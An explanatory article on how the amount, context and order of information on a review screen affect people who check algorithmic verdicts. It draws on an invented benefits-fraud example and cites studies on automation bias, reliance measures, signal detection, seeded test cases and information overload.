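# How the amount, context and order of information affect people who review algorithmic outputs

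## What does a reviewer do, and how can a screen change the decision?

In algorithmic review, a person (the reviewer) checks an algorithm's output and can accept, change or reject it. The verdict is the algorithm's conclusion about a case, such as "fraud", "match" or "inaccurate". The evidence is the material from which someone could reach a conclusion without the algorithm, such as bank statements, an X-ray or the original of a disputed quotation. Governments increasingly require this kind of review, but Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that they may mistake the presence of a human for human judgement.

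Reviewers usually see both the case and the algorithm's output on a screen. The screen's designer has already decided how much information it shows, which facts and colours surround each item, and what comes first. The amount, context and order of information can therefore change a decision even when the case and the algorithm stay the same.

### What the algorithm hands over

Algorithms differ in how much of the decision they leave to the reviewer. Those that output only a score leave the most. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes the output as the probability that a request is fraudulent. A flag shows only that a score is above a threshold. In the same system, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, requests above the relevant threshold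 go to staff for review. A flag doesn't show how far above the threshold a request scored, and it makes it easier to mistake a suspicion for a finding. When DWP began asking banks to flag certain benefit accounts, its announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, cautioned that a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing.

A ranked list offers several possibilities in order, as when a fingerprint system returns the prints most similar to one from a crime scene. The reviewer still has to choose, but only from what the search returned. A recommendation names an action. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, compared several interface designs, including one that displayed a patient's overall risk regardless of treatment and one that named the treatment to give. A clinician who sees only the risk must still decide what to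 do about it.

Language models add written answers, which can combine a score, a recommendation and a page of reasons. These answers are awkward to review because their faults are hard to notice. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a confidently stated wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

### An invented example: the flagged benefit claim

Suppose a benefits office pays a housing allowance to low-income tenants. Every night an algorithm scores each claim from 0 to 100. Claims that score 80 or above go into an officer's queue, and the officer opens the first one the next morning.

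The largest thing on the officer's screen is a red box at the top left with the score, 87, and the words "Likely fraud". Three reasons are listed next to it: the claimant's bank account also appears on another claim, the claimant has changed address twice in sixty days, and the declared earnings are low for that occupation. The claim history is below the reasons, with the date of the first award, the payments since, and a note from a colleague who looked at the claim last year and found the rent "a bit high". The tenancy agreement, bank statements, payroll record and letters are behind a tab marked "Documents". The two buttons at the bottom are "Approve", which accepts the verdict and suspends the payment, and "Override", which rejects the verdict, lets the payment continue and opens a box where the officer must write her reasons. A counter in the corner shows that 34 claims remain.

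The claim is genuine. The claimant shares the account with her sister, who also receives the allowance, and a letter in the documents tab explains this.

The score and the words in the red box are the algorithm's verdict, and the documents and history are evidence. The three reasons fall somewhere in between, because they point to evidence but the algorithm picked them to explain its own score.

The invented officer's screen shows the verdict first, largest and in red, but a real screen can leave it out. DWP does not show a risk rating to the staff who decide whether to pay or refuse advances that the model has marked as high risk, and it does not tell them that a model made the referral. It also mixes in requests from a control group, so staff can tell little about a request from the fact that it reached them. DWP says the purpose is to reduce human bias.

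### One review from start to finish

A review begins when the officer notices something that needs explaining. The algorithm has already done much of this work by choosing her cases. Within the claim, she looks first at the red box and then at the three reasons. She is less likely to notice a fourth oddity, such as an expired tenancy agreement, if it is behind a tab, and the more items there are on the screen, the easier it is to miss.

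The reviewer may then search for more information, and she can have too little as well as too much. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argues that a person must have information besides the algorithm's output to contribute anything to the decision; a bank employee who sees only a credit score can do little except repeat it. A recent British case shows how much one independent source can help. The tax authority, HMRC, matched Child Benefit claims against airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than twelve weeks. For the first full rollout, in August 2025, it removed an early check against payroll records. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the change led to far more wrongful suspensions, and over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments stopped without warning. HMRC then restored the check.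 Payroll records provide evidence about where somebody lives that does not depend on the airline data, whereas extra copies of the travel record would have given reviewers more to read but no new evidence.

At the upper limit, the sisters' letter could be on page forty of a scanned file. Order also affects how an officer searches. An officer who has just read "Likely fraud" may open the bank statements looking for fraud, while one who has read nothing may open them to see who pays the rent.

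Next she weighs what she has found. Meyer regards this as a major difficulty of such work, because a reviewer who gives the algorithm the wrong weight can make a worse decision than either the person or the algorithm would have made alone. Context directly affects that weight. An officer who thinks a flagged claim is almost certainly fraudulent will need a great deal of evidence to clear it. She might reconsider if she knew how such reviews tend to end. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports research by the Administrative Fairness Lab which found that only 21% of DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which examine existing Universal Credit claims, identify payment errors. The colleague's remark about the rent is also context, but the colleague may have spent only a minute on the file.

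The officer can approve with one click, but overriding takes a click and a written paragraph. The consequences for the officer are unequal too. Meyer observes that when a system is mostly right, a person who wrongly overrides it causes a failure that following it would have avoided, though a person who follows it into an error is hardly safe either. Earlier cases can also affect the decision, so the officer may review claim 34 differently from claim 1. Spatola reports from his own research that people who had worked with direct answers from a system came to rely on it more and later missed even obvious errors in its guidance.

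The officer's last step is to add a note to the claim history, where the next officer will read it early and may give it too much weight. The note records an independent opinion if she writes down her own view before she sees the score, but it may only justify her decision if she writes it afterwards.

### Automation bias, reliance and anchoring

The terms for what can go wrong come largely from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and how to design equipment, displays and procedures to suit them. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the field's work on automation from theories of how people perform with automated systems to designs in which the division of labour changes during the work. Its classic settings are the cockpit and the control room, where an operator watches instruments and an automatic aid signals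 what needs attention. Meyer borrows a definition from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens under which automation is any device that does all or part of a job that a person did or conceivably could do, which covers a fraud flag in a benefits office as well as an autopilot.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong cue, as when the officer suspends the sister's payment because the box is red. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not raise it, as when the officer reads the three reasons, finds them harmless and never sees that the tenancy has expired.

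Skitka measured both in a simplified flying task in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, and Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false instructions on six others. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, though a correct instrument was in plain view.

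Participants who had the aid estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so overestimating it cannot explain why they followed it. They also gave more correct responses overall than those without it, about 89 in 100 against 84, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. An organisation that looked only at the total would have seen the improvement and missed the new errors.

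Experience does not eliminate the problem seen in students using a joystick. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on airline-style scenarios. Accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable on their own checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about any officer's note on what she looked at. Skitka extended the research to control rooms with a set of nuclear-power scenarios. In a recent randomised trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy.

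A second kind of omission error occurs in an office that reviews only what the algorithm flags, because a fraudulent claim with a score of 60 never reaches the officer. No improvement to her screen can prevent this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the US food-assistance programme, gives some idea of the effect. When the AI caught 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing AI flags alone, and 25 reached it by also using ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases. When the AI caught all the errors it could detect, the counts rose only to 21 and 27. These figures depend on assumed rates of detection and correction.

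Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, while automation bias describes a way of working. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The officer over-relies if she suspends the sister's payment, and under-relies if she clears a claim that the algorithm rightly flagged. She can over-rely without automation bias if she reads every document carefully and reaches the same wrong conclusion as the algorithm. Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. An officer may distrust the score but follow it because 34 claims are waiting. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so much of what researchers know about reliance concerns people who do not do the job professionally.

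Anchoring happens when a value or opinion that someone sees first influences their later judgement. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, using anchors that were irrelevant to the question. An algorithm's score is usually relevant, so its influence is harder to fault, since a sensible person should move some way towards good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, though the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. Performance generally improved with the AI's help, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave up the right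 answer for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one aspect of automation bias. Information from people can also act as an anchor, as the colleague's note about the rent could.

### Why a copy adds little

A second judge is useful only if he makes errors on different cases from the first. Amoei and colleagues give an example with a clinician and a language model, and the same numbers can be applied to a benefits office. Out of 1,000 claims, the officer, judging without the score, is wrong on 95 and the algorithm on 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.5% × 7.5% of the claims, or about 7, and the officer would be right on 68 of the algorithm's 75 errors. In the example, both are wrong on 15 claims, roughly twice as many, perhaps because some claims are hard for anybody. That leaves 60 errors that the officer could correct.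 If she copies the algorithm, she repeats all 75 errors and corrects none.

A reviewer's independence can reduce errors but doesn't guarantee that it will. The officer in this example is also wrong on 80 claims that the algorithm gets right, so if her view always prevailed, the office would make 95 errors instead of the algorithm's 75. The gain depends on how the office decides the 140 claims on which she and the algorithm disagree. Amoei and colleagues would send those claims to a second, independent person.

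Experiments suggest that unaided people correctly answer some questions that an AI gets wrong, and that help from the AI tends to reduce this advantage. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, counting the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Unaided humans were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%, and on 12.7% of all questions the humans were right and the AI was wrong. The researchers then gave raters up to three candidate answers from the AI, in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall human accuracy changed little, to 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole fall. *When Do Humans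 and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in the reading of medical images and heart traces. In the four settings where humans and the AI together did no better than the more accurate of the two alone, the AI was more accurate than the unaided humans, and the humans did not correct its errors.

A language model can also copy the reviewer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model that answered after the clinician reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. If an officer types her suspicion into a chat window and the model agrees, it may only be repeating her view.

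When reviewers copy an algorithm's judgements, they also distort the figures an organisation uses to assess it. DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when the human decision maker refuses payment. This test is fair as long as staff do not know which requests the model flagged. On the invented screen, the count would rise each time an officer pressed "Approve" without opening the documents, and the algorithm would appear to be improving.

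## How can one tell whether a screen has improved judgement?

To tell whether a redesigned review screen has improved judgement, an office needs to know the correct answer to at least some cases. The rate at which reviewers agree with the algorithm is easy to count, but it may rise because reviewers have become better at recognising good outputs or because they have stopped reading. It also helps to know what each reviewer thought before seeing the algorithm's output.

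### When the reviewer and the algorithm disagree

In most experiments on reliance, the participant judges a case alone, sees the algorithm's advice and judges again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. If the advice and both judgements can each only be right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences. The four more informative ones are those in which only the person or only the algorithm is right at first. In the other four, both start out right or both start out wrong, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves such cases out of its main reliance measures because agreement from the start doesn't clearly show reliance.

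| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly followed the algorithm |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly kept her own view |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly kept her own view |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly followed the algorithm |

Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on these outcomes in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions. Relative AI reliance is how often the reviewer ends up right when her first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she ends up right when her first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. An ideal reviewer scores 100% on both. Someone who always copies the algorithm scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

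The earlier benefits office example shows why both measures are necessary. Of the 1,000 claims, the officer alone was wrong on 80, the algorithm alone on 60, and both on 15. Suppose that on the old screen she switches to the right answer on 60 of the 80 and keeps her own right answer on 30 of the 60. Her relative AI reliance is 75%, her relative self-reliance is 50%, and she makes 20 + 30 + 15 = 65 errors. On a new screen she switches on 72 of the 80 but keeps her own answer on only 18 of the 60. The measures are now 90% and 30%, and she still makes 8 + 42 + 15 = 65 errors. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but she now lets through 57 of the algorithm's errors instead of 45.

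Experiments have found trade-offs of this kind. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples. The sizes of both differences are uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from 1 to 25%.

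A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people's judgement has not improved. If the advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

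Override rates are even less informative because they don't take the correct answer into account. In the benefits office, the officer overrides the algorithm on 50 of 1,000 claims with the old screen and 26 with the new one, but makes 65 errors with each. Accuracy can also change while the override rate stays the same. If all 50 overrides fell on the algorithm's errors, 25 errors would remain, and if all 50 fell on correct outputs, there would be 125. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of two common research measures, the agreement fraction (the share of final decisions that match the algorithm's) and the switch fraction (the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the algorithm's answer).

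### Weight of advice

When the output is a number, a reviewer can move part of the way towards it. Weight of advice measures how far she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 20 points, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure distinguishes someone who moved towards the algorithm's answer from someone who started near it, even when their final answers are equally close to it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used it for this reason to compare ways of presenting a model.

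The weight a person gives to advice can also indicate how good they think it is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people average in proportion to perceived precision, a weight of w means that they treat the advice as w ÷ (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 therefore means that they treat the two as equally precise. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mean weight in studies of advice is typically about 0.3, which would mean that people treat advice as less than half as precise as their own estimate.

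The formula gives undefined or extreme weights when the advice is equal or close to the first estimate. If both are 40, it divides by zero. If the first estimate is 40, the advice is 41 and the pathologist settles on 45 after another look at the slide, the weight is 5. She may also move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight. In one experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 0.67% of the weights were undefined and 2.67% fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers treated the undefined weights as missing and changed the others to the nearer limit, which is common practice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) instead allowed weights of up to 5, to include people who become more confident than the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* uses absolute distances, so a pathologist who moves from 40 to 30 on seeing 60 gets the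 same 0.5 as one who moves to 50. Two studies that report a "weight of advice" may therefore have treated the same answers differently.

An average weight can also hide how a person uses advice. Love and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30%. Her mean weight is 0.3, though she never compromises. Soll and Larrick found something similar when they plotted individual weights, which clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues then asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with enough trials to study each person separately. Simple averaging described most participants best in that task. A designer would want to know which pattern a screen produces, because adopting 30% of the outputs unread is a different problem from giving every output a modest weight.

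The distance between the advice and a person's own estimate may also affect how much weight they give it, but findings differ. Love and colleagues cite one study in which people gave distant advice less weight, one in which they gave it more, and one that found no effect. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter propose estimating the influence of advice by regression instead of calculating a ratio for each answer, in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (2024).

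Measuring exactly how much weight a reviewer gave an algorithm's estimate does not show whether she was right to change her own. A pathologist might raise her estimate of the proportion of tumour cells in a slide to 50% after seeing the algorithm's. If the true proportion is 40%, deferring to the algorithm made her less accurate, and if it is 60%, she should have raised her estimate further.

### Sensitivity and criterion

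An ordinary screen doesn't record a reviewer's first judgement, but one can use signal detection theory to assess her final decisions alone if somebody knows which outputs were wrong. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects.

Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and F the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then:

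d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. In this model, every output gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. The impressions from right outputs form one bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form a second curve of the same width, centred on a stronger impression. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The reviewer objects when an impression passes her threshold, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that she is reluctant to object. Someone who rejects outputs at random has a d′ of zero, however many she rejects.

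Suppose an office tries two screens on 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Right outputs rejected (F) | 20% | 7.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.68 | about 1.68 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | about 0.59 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 10 | 20 |
| Right outputs rejected | 190 | about 72 |
| Total mistakes | 200 | about 92 |

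Reviewers using screen B decide correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 80% on screen A, but they miss twice as many of the algorithm's errors. They need more evidence before they object, but they can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones equally well on both screens. If a redesign only makes reviewers object less readily, instructing them to do so might have had the same effect with less work.

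Accuracy is a poor guide here because errors are rare. A person who accepted all 1,000 outputs without looking would make only 50 mistakes, fewer than reviewers make with either screen. The choice between the screens depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Screen A prevents 10 missed errors but causes about 118 more wrongful rejections, so it is better only if a missed error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. In the benefits office, a missed error means that a genuine claimant loses her rent money, while a wrongful rejection means that a fraudulent payment continues.

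Benk and Miller (2026, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*) used these measures to look for changes that accuracy alone would not show. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. The sets contained misleading words, and the AI's help, generated beforehand with GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. One group had no help. Three groups received a recommendation, one with nothing else, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation, which Benk and Miller call a hypothesis-driven design. Everyone did ten trials with feedback and then ten without.

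Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people who had no help. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. In the first two groups, it also fell from the training trials to the test trials. The hypothesis-driven group's criterion was 0.09 lower than that of the group without help, which was not a significant difference, but its members took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the recommendation alone. People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ.

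A "hit" in this experiment meant detecting a theme, whereas H in the example above refers to detecting an algorithm's error. The lower criterion therefore resembles an officer's greater readiness to call a claim fraudulent, and does not directly measure her readiness to object to a verdict. The evidence for the hypothesis-driven design is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the estimates for that design and the plain recommendation differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. The case for measuring the criterion is stronger, because a forensic laboratory that checked only accuracy would not have noticed that its analysts had begun to accept weaker matches.

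### The person alone, the algorithm alone and both together

A test of a review screen needs to compare how well people do alone, how well the algorithm does alone, and how well they do together on comparable cases. The benefits officer made 95 errors alone, the algorithm made 75 alone, and together they made 65, so the combination beat both. If the algorithm alone had made only 40 errors, 65 would have been a poor result, even though it was fewer than the officer made alone.

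In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They call it "augmentation" when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" when the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between set options, as reviewers do. In tasks where people created something, there was a gain of 0.19, but it could have been due to chance.

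The benefit of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. Where people did, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone, and where the AI did, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, a screen that works well with experienced reviewers could fail with new ones.

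These experiments mostly predate current language models, and the average may have depended on their date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Newer evidence, however, doesn't show that better AI has solved the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular office will perform.

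Synergy isn't always the right standard, because law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. In those cases, the practical question is whether people do better with the screen than without it. The result for the algorithm alone is still useful because it shows how much human review raises or lowers accuracy.

### Seeded cases

In everyday work nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so an office can plant seeded cases, which have known answers, among the ordinary ones. If it plants 50 wrong outputs and the officer catches 40, H is 80%. It must plant right outputs as well, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The known answers must come from a source other than the algorithm or an earlier reviewer who saw its output. Otherwise the test would again measure only agreement. Decisions on seeded cases must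 not take effect, so that no tenant loses a payment because of a test.

A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share an officer catches. If an officer catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to tell screen A from screen B. If they catch 40 of 50, the interval is about 67% to 89%. An office that wants to compare screens will usually have to pool results from many officers, and it may learn little about any one of them.

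The planted errors should also resemble those the algorithm makes. Crude errors, such as a claimant aged 140, will make the officers look more careful than they are. Errors that appear far more often than real ones will have the same effect, because people tend to miss rare targets. If an office adds 50 wrong outputs to 1,000 that already include 50 wrong ones, it nearly doubles the error rate its officers see.

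### How a test can change what it measures

If officers learn the answers to those planted cases, they may come to underrate the algorithm. Raji and Liu (2025) call this a "low trust" effect in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* and include it in a mathematical model of how people respond to algorithmic advice. In their model, people can also become more likely to follow advice when they see it often, and less likely when too many cases are flagged as high-risk for them to act on them all.

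The model was developed with an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in mind. A judge there, deciding whether to release people before trial, saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. The standard analysis of such an experiment assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the decision in another. But a judge who wants to be consistent may largely ignore a score that is missing half the time, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of always showing the score.

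Suppose that a judge's chance of following a recommendation she disagrees with is 30%, plus 40 percentage points multiplied by the share of cases in which she sees a recommendation. The chance is then 50% if she sees one in half her cases and 70% if she always sees one. Suppose too that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. The trial that alternates cases would measure a rise of 10 points, while a trial that gave one judge the score in every case and another judge no scores would measure a rise of 14. The flag effect would create the opposite bias, so alternating cases would exaggerate the score's influence.

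Raji and Liu also simulated other designs with data from the Wisconsin trial. Changing how often each simulated judge saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The model generated the judges' reactions, so the simulations show how large the distortion could be but don't measure its actual size. An office testing a new screen can still reduce the risk of distortion by giving the screen to some officers for all their claims and to others for none. The test needs a good number of officers, since with only two, any difference might come from the officers rather than the screen.

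Practice and feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. When participants received explanations without feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, by 0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. Officers who work with a screen for months may do better than these experiments suggest, but there is little reason to expect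 this unless they find out which claims were really fraudulent.

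## How much information about the case should the reviewer see?

A reviewer can catch an algorithm's error only if she sees evidence that reveals it. Facts help her when they are relevant to the decision and add to what she already knows. An office that shows her the whole file as a precaution may include many facts that do neither, and experiments since the 1960s suggest that extra facts often make people more confident without making them more accurate.

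### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), the psychologist Paul Slovic told investment researchers about an experiment with eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict results from horses' past performances. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence on how analysts use evidence, describes the method. From a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record, the handicappers chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most like to have. They then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races four times, with more of their chosen variables each time, and stated how confident they were.

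Collins's *Additional information* reports the results for picking the winner. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

| Facts about each horse | Winners picked correctly | Winners the handicappers expected to pick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% |

Individually, three of the eight handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) also quotes Slovic's talk as reporting that the handicappers often changed their rankings when they judged a race a second time, and did so more when they had more information.

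Stuart Oskamp found a similar result in 1965, in an experiment that the Center for the Study of Intelligence also describes. Thirty-two people with varying experience in psychology read about one person's life in four instalments, and after each one they answered 25 multiple-choice questions about that person's personality. Guessing would have scored 20%. Oskamp reported that accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

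Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) later found the same gap between confidence and accuracy in the three studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. They suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use well. In one of the studies, experts on college football predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Extra information can even make predictions less accurate. Collins reports that people who predicted basketball results from performance statistics did worse when they also learned the teams' names. In a betting experiment described in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed that the names helped them.

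If officers seek a second opinion only on claims they feel unsure about, they will seek fewer once the screen shows more facts, even if they make just as many mistakes.

The handicapper experiment is weaker evidence that extra facts are useless. Slovic described it as still in progress, and with 320 predictions at each level of information, a gain of two or three percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The handicappers also received their favourite variables first, so the later ones were those they considered less useful. They had already ranked the horses in each race before they received the new facts, and those rankings may have anchored the later ones. An officer who sees 40 facts at once has made no earlier judgment that could anchor her, but nothing in the experiment suggests that she would judge her own accuracy any better.

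### Irrelevant facts can weaken good evidence

Irrelevant facts take time to read and may also change a reviewer's judgment. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported that people made less extreme predictions about a person when irrelevant details accompanied the useful information. They called this the dilution effect.

A calculation shows why it is an error. Suppose an officer thinks that a claim is as likely to be fraudulent as genuine. She then learns a fact that is nine times as common in fraudulent claims as in genuine ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by nine. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. The screen also shows the weekday on which the claimant applied, the length of her surname and whether her house number is odd. Each of these is equally common in fraudulent and genuine claims,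 so it multiplies the odds by one:

9 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 9, and the probability stays at 90%

An officer who averages instead of multiplying will treat each uninformative fact as a vote for 50%:

(90% + 50% + 50% + 50%) ÷ 4 = 60%

If the office suspends payments at 80%, three uninformative facts reverse the decision. Dilution can also hurt a genuine claimant. A letter that should reduce the probability of fraud to 10% would reduce it only to 40% if the officer averaged the letter with the same three facts.

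Shanteau found a similar pattern in 1975 with coloured beads. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and another held the reverse. Participants watched an experimenter draw beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back. After every two beads, they estimated the probability that the beads were coming from the mostly white box. The first two beads were white. Each of the next two pairs contained one white bead and one red, which cancel each other out. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the right answer was about 84% throughout. The average estimate began at 69.3%, then fell to 64.0% and 60.6%.

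Researchers disagree about what causes the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to a rule of everyday communication, that people assume whatever someone tells them is relevant. An officer could reasonably assume the same about a house number on her screen, since somebody at the office decided to put it there. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. If so, a detail that doesn't fit an officer's picture of a fraudster would weaken her suspicion, and one that does fit could strengthen it, though neither is evidence of fraud. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions the usual conclusion that people combine evidence wrongly.

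The averaging formula is therefore a simple illustration and won't predict how far a particular officer's judgment will move. If Peters and Rothbart are right, an office can't even assume that clutter makes its reviewers more cautious.

### Information overload

Information overload occurs when people have more information than they can process. Researchers commonly draw the relationship between the amount of information and the quality of decisions as an upside-down U, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Decisions improve with more information up to a threshold, then get worse because people become confused, lose sight of priorities and find it harder to recall what they saw earlier.

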